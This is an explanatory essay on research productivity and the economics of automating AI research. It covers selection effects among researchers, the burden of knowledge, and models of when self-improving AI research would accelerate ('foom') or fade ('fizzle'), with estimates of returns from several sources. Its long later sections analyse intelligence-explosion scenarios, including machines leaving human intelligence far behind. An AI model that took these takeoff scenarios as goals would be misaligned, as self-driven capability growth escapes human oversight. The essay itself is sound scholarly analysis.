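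People who changed jobs provide a second clue, since those least committed to research are probably the most likely to leave it. After adjusting for gender, race and Hispanic origin, Ekerdt and Wu found that people who left research had earned 5.2% less than those who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate jobs had earned 13.4% more than the colleagues they left. This suggests that people on the borderline are less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate in other work. A separate government survey showed the same pattern for moves into and out of science and engineering.

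Pay can also become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability. In the model, someone who is 10% more able always earns 10% more. If employers began paying a larger premium for the same difference in ability, perhaps because computers made the best engineers more valuable, inequality would rise without any change in who became a researcher. According to Ekerdt and Wu's November 2024 version, pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less, which suggests some such wider cause. The model treats all those workers as equally able, so selection can't explain the increase among them.

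Ekerdt and Wu report how sensitive their result is to small changes in the measured growth in inequality. Based on that sensitivity, if a tenth of the growth in inequality among both researchers and other graduates had some other cause, the estimated fall in ability would shrink from 52.6% to about 45%.

The model also assumes that college selects for general ability, and uses the data only to estimate how strong that selection is. Research by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee supports this assumption. They estimated that graduates' pay advantage would have risen by 30% more if colleges had not been admitting less able students, and the model's estimate is 32%. But the studies of unused talent found many able children whose family circumstances kept them from becoming inventors. If college expanded partly by admitting such people, average ability would have fallen by less.

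Finally, the 52.6% measures only the effect of changes in who became a researcher. Better schooling could have made everyone more able and so offset some of the fall.

### Test scores and Danish doctoral students

Test scores are a useful check because they don't depend on pay. Young Americans in two long-running government surveys took the same military aptitude test. One group was born around 1960 and the other in the early 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu compared the members of each group who went on to work in science and engineering, and found that scores were lower and more spread out in the later group. Scores in other occupations didn't change in this way, so the fall wasn't part of a general decline. But the comparison covers only about 20 years, and many scientists and engineers don't do research.

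Denmark provides a more direct test, because a 2002 policy change increased the number of doctoral students. Ekerdt and Wu describe a study by Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato, which found that this expansion was associated with a substantial drop in the students' average IQ. General trends in test scores are usually slow, so they are unlikely to explain such a quick drop. Although the study measured IQ rather than research output, it suggests that standards fall when a country adds places faster than it adds qualified applicants.

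Universities can probably distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones well enough for this to happen, judging by the accuracy of the MIT rankings that Angrist and colleagues studied. A programme that admits more people from the same pool will therefore tend to take weaker applicants. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato conclude that research subsidies achieve less than standard models predict, because some of the money pays for less able recruits. They argue that subsidising education at the same time would make research subsidies more effective.

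Price had expected a large fall in average ability. Cole and Meyer's result for American physicists doesn't rule this out, because their test required only one citation, which even much weaker recruits could get.

### How selection changes forecasts of growth

If average ability has fallen, research input has grown more slowly than the number of researchers, and ideas have become harder to find more slowly than a headcount suggests. With λ = 1,

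β = (growth in number of researchers + growth in average ability) / growth of technology

Ekerdt and Wu worked through an example in which technology grows by 1.5% a year and the population by 1%. The first row of the table follows from their values of β.

| | Ignoring selection | Allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research input | 2.6% a year | 1.4% a year |
| β | 1.72 | 0.93 |
| Long-run growth of income per person | 0.58% a year | 1.08% a year |

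Long-run growth is almost twice as high in the second column, so income per person would double in about 65 years instead of 120. This example uses an earlier estimate of the fall in ability, but the 2026 estimate is also about 1.2% a year, so updating it would barely change the results.

Ekerdt and Wu show why dividing research spending by graduate pay, as Bloom and colleagues did, doesn't remove the selection effect if the average graduate has also become less able. Research spending equals the wage per unit of ability times researchers' total ability, and average pay equals the same wage times average ability. Dividing the first by the second cancels the wage and leaves total ability divided by average ability, which is the number of researchers.

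In their 2020 article, Bloom and colleagues put β for the US economy at 3.1, a little below the 3.4 in their working paper. Research input grew by 4.3% a year, so subtracting 1.2 percentage points for falling ability would reduce β to about 2.2. The adjustment is rough because their data begin in the 1930s and the estimates of ability begin in 1960. A β of 2.2 still implies steeply diminishing returns. The number of American researchers points to a similar conclusion. It rose sixfold while growth stayed roughly flat, so each researcher's contribution to growth fell by a factor of about six. Selection accounts for a factor of about two, which leaves a factor of about three for harder problems and everything else.

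Selection effects end when research stops growing as a share of the workforce. If one worker in 70 is a researcher and that share stays the same, a larger population will contain more researchers of the same average ability. Duplicated effort, which a λ below 1 represents, depends instead on the number of researchers, so it can keep reducing each person's contribution as long as that number grows.

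### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the growth models), proposed a different explanation. His 2009 paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* starts from the fact that every generation is born knowing nothing. If reaching the frontier of a field takes more knowledge than it used to, newcomers can study longer or learn a narrower part of the field. Studying longer leaves less time for research, while those who specialize need teams to solve problems that one person could once have solved alone.

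Jones tested these predictions on inventors and found that they were making their first invention later in life, becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?* reports that the number of patents per researcher had also declined. These trends fit the theory well, though each could have other causes. Teams might have grown because communication became cheaper, and people might have started later because permanent jobs became scarcer.

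Lost time alone would have a fairly small effect. If people retire at 65 and the starting age for research rises by one year per decade, from 25 to 31 over 60 years, a research career shrinks from 40 years to 34, a loss of 15%. That is about 0.3% a year, compared with the 1.2% a year that Ekerdt and Wu attribute to selection. For the burden of knowledge to have a large effect, the lost years would have to be unusually productive, or specialisation would have to reduce researchers' output substantially.

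There is some evidence that researchers are most productive early in their careers. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) studied 5.6 million biomedical papers and found that the quality of scientists' work declines over their careers. Simple averages hide the decline because less able scientists tend to stop publishing sooner, so the older authors who remain are abler on average. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes a study of 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. The study measured disruption and novelty (combining ideas that nobody had connected before).

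The Chicago study measured a scientist's age from their first publication, not from birth, and the difference matters for the burden of knowledge. If creativity declines with age, longer training uses up some of a scientist's best years. If it declines with time in a field, as people become attached to its ideas, someone who starts at 31 may have the same productive early period as someone who starts at 25, only later.

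The loss from specialisation is harder to measure. If a problem needs a chemist, a statistician and a programmer, three people will share the credit for solving it. Patents per researcher would fall to a third if each of them worked on it for as long as one person used to, but wouldn't change if they divided the work and finished in a third of the time. The true loss is somewhere in between, and includes the time specialists spend explaining things to each other.

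Economics provides a limited test of how far newcomers depend on more experienced colleagues. In *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026) examined nearly 500,000 publications and working papers by more than 100,000 economists since 1886. They found that the mix of junior and senior economists on research teams had remained stable. That mix might have changed if newcomers increasingly needed senior colleagues to guide them to the frontier. But the result doesn't rule out a growing burden of knowledge, which could also lead newcomers to work with other newcomers who have different specialities.

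The burden doesn't have to grow as fast as knowledge does. Textbooks condense old results, better theories replace many separate facts with one principle, and researchers can use tools without learning how they work. A biologist, for example, can use a statistical program without knowing how to write one. The burden depends on how much existing knowledge a newcomer still has to learn, which nobody has measured well.

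### Telling selection from the burden of knowledge

Selection and the burden of knowledge both reduce what the average researcher contributes, but they should differ in whom they affect and for how long.

| | Selection effect | Burden of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes less? | Recent recruits, on average | Newcomers at every level of ability |
| What happens to the very best researchers? | They are as productive as before | They also start later or know a narrower field |
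| When does the decline end? | When research stops growing as a share of the workforce | When newcomers no longer have more to learn than their predecessors |
| What happens in a new field? | Average ability depends on whom it attracts | The burden is light, because there is little to learn |

Patent records show that inventors who started more recently do less well, but the records can't show which explanation is right. Ekerdt and Wu grouped American inventors by the decade of their first patent. For each inventor, they took the patents granted in the first ten years of the inventor's career and counted the citations each patent received within ten years of being granted. The results in the table are adjusted for patent year, technology type and number of co-inventors.

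| First patent | Citations, compared with inventors who started in the 1980s |
|---|---|
| 1990s | 13% fewer |
| 2000s | 29% fewer |
| 2010s | 42% fewer |

Inventors who started in the 2000s and 2010s also produced fewer breakthrough patents than those who started in the 1980s. This doesn't conflict with Fort and colleagues' finding that breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D have risen, because Ekerdt and Wu compared inventors who patented in the same year. Their results don't show whether inventors overall were doing better or worse than in the past.

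Ekerdt and Wu caution that these results may reflect experience instead of ability. Among people patenting in 2005, those who started in 1998 had more practice than those who started in 2003, and no statistical method can fully separate the effects of starting date, calendar year and experience. Average experience was about two years in each group, which makes the problem less serious. But if the burden of knowledge means inventors now gain less from each year of experience, newer inventors would look worse even if they were just as able.

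Another weakness is that the comparison covers only the first ten years of each career, so inventors who started in the 1980s never appear in the same year as those who started in the 2010s. The 42% therefore comes from linking comparisons between neighbouring decades, and any bias in favour of earlier starters can build up from one decade to the next. Such a bias could arise if less able inventors stop patenting sooner, as less able biomedical scientists stop publishing sooner, because the earlier starters still patenting in a given year would then be unusually able.

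The test scores and the Danish study are better evidence of selection, because they measure ability without relying on research output. They make it likely that average ability has fallen, but don't confirm that it has halved. For the burden of knowledge, there is good evidence that researchers start later and specialise more, but weaker evidence on how much this reduces progress.

### Copying a model instead of training a person

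An AI developer can run many copies of the same model, all equally able, whereas a university that hires a thousand researchers will usually have to accept some weaker candidates. S can therefore grow in proportion to the number of copies, without the adjustment that Ekerdt and Wu make for human researchers.

Something like a selection effect could still occur if computing power is scarce. A developer might use its best model for the hardest problems and a weaker one that uses less computing power for the rest, so that average ability falls as the total amount of work grows. Identical copies also share the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand people with varied abilities might find solutions that a thousand copies of one model would all miss. These shared gaps and mistakes would lower λ.

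Copying also changes the burden of knowledge. If newcomers to a field need an extra year of study, a thousand new researchers need a thousand extra years between them. A developer trains a model once and can then copy what it has learned. If training costs T, running one copy for a year costs c and the developer uses N copy-years in total, each copy-year costs

c + T/N

Suppose training a model costs as much as running 10,000 copies of it for a year. If the model is used for 1,000 copy-years, the total cost per copy-year is eleven times the running cost. Over 1,000,000 copy-years, training adds only 1% to the running cost. If the amount to be learned doubled and training costs doubled too, each of those million copy-years would cost only about 1% more. A single model can also learn many fields, so a project may not need a separate specialist for each one.

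Some of the burden would remain. Developers have to pay for training again when they build a new model. A model doesn't know about discoveries made after its training, so each copy has to read about them, which uses computing power every time. Training also can't easily supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to get unreliable laboratory equipment to work.

Estimates of β based on human research may therefore be too high for AI researchers working on the same problems, because they attribute the effects of weaker recruits and longer training to ideas getting harder to find. In Ekerdt and Wu's example for the whole economy, allowing for selection alone raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, just above the level at which growth could speed up without more people. That result assumes that λ is 1 and can't be applied directly to AI research. The number of people working on AI has grown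 quickly, but high pay may have attracted more able people to the field. In that case, a headcount would understate the growth in research input, and the estimate of β for AI would be too low.

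## What changes when AI does the research

In the examples so far, growth in the number of researchers didn't depend on how fast technology improved. If AI systems do the research, it does, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which can then improve the software further.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI systems can do every task in AI research, and a developer runs them on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be inference efficiency, the amount of work an AI system of a given ability does with each unit of computation. Research input is then

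S = cA

where c stands for the developer's computing power and doesn't change. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting cA in place of S in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ (cA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the larger workforce pushes the growth rate up (through λ) while harder problems push it down (through β). The result depends on r, which is λ/β:

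- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.
- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, so progress fades.

The threshold is 1 because each doubling of total research means doing as much again as everyone has done so far, which is twice as much as the previous doubling required. If r is above 1, each doubling also more than doubles the workforce, so the next one takes less time.

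Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive the condition in this way. So does Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for the two main outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had made the same substitution decades earlier. (Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

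The table shows three cases in which λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The last row shows how long ten doublings would take if the number of researchers never changed.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.6) | β = 0.8 (r = 1) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 9.7 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 12 months | 12.1 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 47 years |
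| Growth rate after ten doublings | 8 times the initial rate | unchanged | 1/16 of the initial rate |
| All ten doublings, fixed workforce | 75 years | 344 years | about 3,200 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With β at 1.2, progress slows over time, but the ten doublings still take 47 years instead of 3,200. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, though AI could still make research much faster.

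With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 5.3 years in total, so A becomes infinite at that point in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The infinite result shows only that the equation must stop describing reality before then.

The result also depends on the form of the equation, which raises A to a constant power. Ord shows that if dA/dt were proportional to A log A, growth would be faster than exponential but A would never become infinite. A blog post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a much weaker feedback, in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so growth would be barely faster than linear. The choice between these forms is a guess, because no one has observed AI doing all of its own research.

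### How people and ideas once fed each other

A loop like this has already occurred in human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the long rise in world population with two assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until the available technology can barely support it. More people then produce more ideas, which support more people. In the simplest version, population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is faster than exponential growth.

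The table gives some of Kremer's figures. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that date to the next date in the full data.

| Date | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Between 5000 BC and 1960, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate rose about 60-fold. The growth rate rose less than in proportion to population, as we would expect if ideas were getting harder to find. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, and wars and plagues sometimes stopped growth for centuries. Kremer also compared societies that had no access to each other's technology. Those that began with more people later had faster technological change and population growth, which supports the claim that more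 people produce more ideas.

The loop could accelerate despite steeply diminishing returns, because a small improvement in technology supported many more people. If land's share of output is one third, which is Kremer's generous estimate, doubling technology allows eight times as many people to live at the same income. Growth then accelerates if β is below 3 (assuming λ is 1). Doubling the efficiency of AI software only doubles the number of AI researchers, so growth accelerates only if β is below 1. But the two thresholds apply to different measures of technology, so a β of 1 for software may be no easier or harder to achieve than a β of 3 for a whole economy.

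The loop broke when people stopped having more children as output rose. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once incomes are high enough, further increases reduce population growth. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Technology has continued to improve, but this no longer makes the number of people who might have ideas grow faster.

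AI could restore the link, because a developer can turn better software into additional researchers without waiting for the population to grow. This new loop could also run much faster than the old one. A child takes more than 20 years to become a researcher, but Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put an improved AI system to work almost immediately.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a period of accelerating growth doesn't show that the acceleration will last. The example is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It fitted the past well, but it didn't account for how people would behave once they were rich.

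### More researchers, faster researchers and better ones

The equation S = cA represents every improvement as an increase in the number of researchers. An AI workforce could also become faster or more capable, which would affect research differently than adding researchers would.

Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers one developer could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. A working day might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers, and Jones counted fewer than 10 million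 worldwide.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need about as much computation to run as today's systems do. If they needed 100 times as much for each day's work, the central estimate would fall to 200,000. The estimate also assumes that the developer uses all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for paying customers.

A workforce of 20 million would be far outside the range in which economists have tested the idea production function. Going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million is a 4,000-fold increase, and with λ at 0.8, ideas would arrive about 760 times as fast. Chan and colleagues caution that the evidence for these models comes from economies growing by a few percent a year, and that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. The returns to parallel effort would probably fall as the workforce grew, so a single value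 of λ is unlikely to hold over that range.

Making researchers faster avoids some of this loss. If λ is 0.8, ten times as many researchers produce 6.3 times as many ideas, because they duplicate some of each other's work. If the same researchers instead work ten times as fast, they do the same work in a tenth of the time, with no more duplication than before. They only get the full tenfold gain if everything they depend on, such as experiments, speeds up too.

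An early argument for rapid progress relied entirely on speed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, which assumes that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Two years after AI systems reach human level, their speed doubles. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and the whole series takes four years. This is the idea production function with λ at 1 and β at zero, meaning no diminishing returns. Adding diminishing returns would change the result only slightly. If the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips also applied to speed, the series would take 4.7 years. A greater problem is the assumption that faster thinking would speed up every part of making chips, including building the factories.

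Better researchers are the hardest to fit into the equation. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum and had help from four strong players. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky cites the game as evidence that people combine their abilities inefficiently. The game also suggests that adding copies of a weaker AI system may not make up for the lack of a stronger one.

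Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection to the standard model directly in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If research input is a single total, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The very large differences in productivity that Bertolotti and colleagues estimated among human researchers support the concern.

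Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does with each unit of computation on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. Even with unlimited computing power, research input can't exceed

L (1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

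where L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited computing power raises research input at most sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. If σ were close to zero, so that every task was essential in fixed proportions, the limits would be only twofold and tenfold.

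Greater capability isn't enough either. If AI could do every task, but the developer's computers could run only as many AI researchers as there were human researchers, research input would just double. For progress to keep accelerating, r has to be above 1 for efficiency, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. If efficiency or automation advances too slowly, it eventually holds back the other.

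In practice, the same research can contribute to both. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that when training becomes more efficient, a developer can spend the savings on a larger model, which usually has new abilities. This makes it harder to estimate how many researchers an improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call the assumption questionable.

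The Radford objection can also be a reason to expect an explosion. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one, then an AI system that became exceptional would add more to research than you would expect from counting its copies. Chan and colleagues list this as one reason r might be higher than existing estimates. Tadepalli's model doesn't capture this possibility well, because it treats each task as something AI either can or can't do. A student and an expert can both choose the next experiment, but the expert may choose much better.

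### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Chalmers, Thorstad and François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, each set out parts of a case against an explosion, although Chalmers did so in order to answer it. Put together, the argument runs:

1. In an intelligence explosion, each gain in a machine's intelligence must bring at least a proportionate gain in its ability to design better machines.
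2. In field after field, further progress has required more and more research.
3. This happens because the remaining problems are harder, so AI researchers will face the same difficulty.
4. Science has been improving its own tools for centuries, and its progress hasn't exploded.
5. Gains will therefore shrink from one generation of machines to the next, and progress will fade before machines far surpass people.

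Chalmers calls the first premise the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in Good's argument. It could fail if the gains halved with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Machines would then never be more than about 21% better than at the start. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, though he thinks a disaster or a decision not to build such machines is a more serious obstacle overall.

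Chalmers replied that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He suggested that Alan Turing's ability to design was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. Thorstad also doubts that the difference between Turing and other people was small, and points out that someone more intelligent than Turing might have been worse at designing computers. These objections are convincing. But an explosion in the amount of research doesn't require so strong a claim as the proportionality thesis. A developer can run more copies of an AI researcher without making any of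 them more intelligent, and Chalmers himself noted that a large increase in speed could have some of the same effects as an increase in intelligence.

The second premise is the best supported part of the argument. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues, along with older studies of medicine and farming. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

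Thorstad explains the third premise by comparing research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easiest fish to catch go first, and those left would be hard for anyone to catch. He accepts that the burden of knowledge causes some of the decline in research productivity and would affect AI much less. But the rest of the decline would remain, and he argues that even a slow decline would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

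That is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the example with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, ten doublings of efficiency reduce research productivity by a factor of 128, but the growth rate still rises eightfold because there are 1,024 times as many researchers. Thorstad's argument shows that β is above zero, but β would have to be above λ to stop the acceleration. In his own example of computer chips, research productivity fell even though r was about 5 (with λ at 1). If the number of chip researchers had risen in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, progress would have accelerated.

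Thorstad also questions how much the extra computing power would achieve. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, the computing power used rose exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in computing power would produce only steady gains in intelligence.

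How much this matters depends on the scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers similarly pointed out that almost any measure of intelligence that explodes can be replaced with a logarithmic one that doesn't. This argument is weak against a large increase in the number of AI researchers, because running twice as many copies takes twice as much efficiency on any scale. It is stronger against Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

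### Chollet on science as a self-improving system

Chollet supplied the fourth premise in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and institutions, designs AI, and that individual brains were never the main obstacle. Science already improves itself, he wrote, since each discovery helps with later ones, yet physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite a huge increase in effort. He expected AI to face the same bottlenecks and difficulties with coordination.

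This claim is based on an earlier post, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), which includes a simple simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same amount of effort available, and choose the most valuable set of discoveries their effort allows. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher produced discoveries worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that the value of each successive researcher's work declines exponentially.

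Chollet then modelled an AI system that speeds up its own research with each discovery. Because each discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, both the total the system can learn and its speed are finite, and its progress falls towards zero. With exponentially growing resources, it could make steady progress, as he believes science has.

The assumptions largely determine this result. An AI system that can gain only a limited amount of knowledge can't improve forever, whatever the other assumptions are. The three figures from the simulation also don't clearly support a constant rate of decline. If the value had kept falling as steeply as it did from the first researcher to the second, the third would have produced about 120 points, not 246. Chollet acknowledges that he had no data on how the value and difficulty of discoveries vary, and that progress might be exponential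 at first if a field contained many large discoveries. The possibility the model describes is still real. If each equal step in AI research took, for example, twice as much work as the last, a workforce that grew in proportion to A would not keep up.

Software efficiency has so far improved exponentially rather than linearly. Forethought cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But the number of people and computers working on improving efficiency was also growing quickly.

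In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blames the way people organise science. He rejects the broader claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, since the world economy has done so. Kremer's data are stronger evidence against that claim, because they show a feedback loop producing faster-than-exponential growth for thousands of years. They also show the loop slowing down, which fits Chollet's expectation that such growth eventually levels off.

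Chollet also argued that no single AI system could do what took civilisation centuries. MIRI's reply cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This refutes any general rule that one system can't outdo the accumulated work of many people. However, Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won. AI research has some quick tests with clear results, but it also involves slow experiments and questions with no agreed way to score the answers.

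### A workforce that grows with its own output

To make such disputes more precise, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down a curve showing how much additional ability a given investment in intelligence produces, then say which curves history has already ruled out. The evidence he considered included computer chips, chess programs and human evolution.

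His argument from evolution, summarised in the reply to Chollet, is that the brains of human ancestors kept growing over the last few million years, so larger brains must have become more worthwhile, presumably because their internal organisation was improving too. This is evidence that returns to intelligence can increase for a long time. But natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so we can't infer from it how much a larger brain adds to the ability to design better brains.

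American research input grew because companies and governments hired more people, and faster progress in a technology didn't automatically add researchers. Under those conditions, growth can stay flat or slow down whether β is 0.2 or 3. So we can't infer from falling research productivity in a slowly growing human workforce what would happen in an AI workforce that doubled every time its software became twice as efficient.

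The history still matters because it provides the only measurements of how steeply returns diminish. If AI research had the β of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, and λ were 1, r would be one third and progress would fade. Estimates of r for AI and other software fall on both sides of 1.

MIRI's reply also offers a thought experiment about whether human thinking limits AI research today. Suppose AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, but their computers were no faster and they could do no new experiments in physics or biology. Yudkowsky guessed, without data, that progress might be 50 times as fast, since the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner. But Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck would imply that progress wouldn't speed up at all, which is hard to believe.

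The sceptics have a stronger case when they question how long an acceleration could last. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers and algorithms have physical and mathematical limits. Suppose λ is 0.8, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and β is 0.5 for the first five doublings but 1.2 for the next five. The ten doublings then take 7.7 years, compared with 4.7 if β had stayed at 0.5, and growth ends up about 30% slower than at the start. Even a temporary acceleration could still make AI software 1,000 times as efficient within a decade.

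That would let a developer run 1,000 times as many AI researchers of the same ability. It wouldn't necessarily produce machines 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as people, which Thorstad reports as one target set by advocates of the singularity. For that, the researchers would have to make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run.

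## Estimates of the returns to AI research

If AI research were fully automated, progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. No AI system does all of its own research yet, so researchers estimate r from past progress in software and assume that AI systems would get the same returns as the people who did that work.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input, much as Fernald and Jones did with technology in the American economy. Tadepalli, for example, puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and the growth of staff at leading AI companies at 0.86, both compounded continuously, which gives an r of 1.07. At these rates, efficiency doubles every 9.0 months and staff every 9.7 months. If AI systems did the research, their number would double along with efficiency, slightly faster than steady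 progress requires.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and expect only rough answers from it. For fields with long, detailed records, they prefer to fit the whole equation and allow for random ups and downs. When only a field's average growth rate is known, they start with a wide range of plausible values and give more weight to those that fit that rate.

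### Chess, image recognition and language models

The most detailed record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes, and estimated an r of 0.83. Epoch AI, which published a summary of the work, gives this estimate more weight than those for other fields because the Stockfish data are better.

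Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of 1.4 for computer vision (software that recognises images). They knew only the average growth in training efficiency over about a decade, and they used the number of people publishing relevant papers as research input. The same method gave 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Their estimate for the whole American economy was about 0.25.

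Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made new estimates in 2025, also from counts of authors, that included language models. In March 2025, Forethought combined evidence from several fields and judged that r was between 1 and 4. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) gave a lower figure.

| Source | Field and data | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess: program efficiency, number of tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
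| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision: training efficiency, number of authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several fields, combined by judgement | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (assumed) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision: number of authors | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models: number of authors | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
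| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly inference efficiency, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Among the estimates with a central value, only the one for language models has an interval entirely above 1. The estimates in the table are not all independent, because Forethought's August figure starts from the computer vision estimate of 1.4, and Tadepalli's uses the same trend as one of its inputs.

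The top of Forethought's March range relies partly on a comparison across all kinds of algorithms. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advises particular caution about this figure. It also lowered its overall range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case in which computing hardware stops growing, the case that matters for a software intelligence explosion.

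The August paper shows how much such figures depend on judgement. It reaches 1.2 in five steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with the estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raise it by 45% for improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools | 4 |
| Lower it by a quarter, because computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
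| Multiply by 9/16, because researchers could no longer look for easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 for the easy improvements that people will have used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final r to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

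### Tadepalli's two conditions

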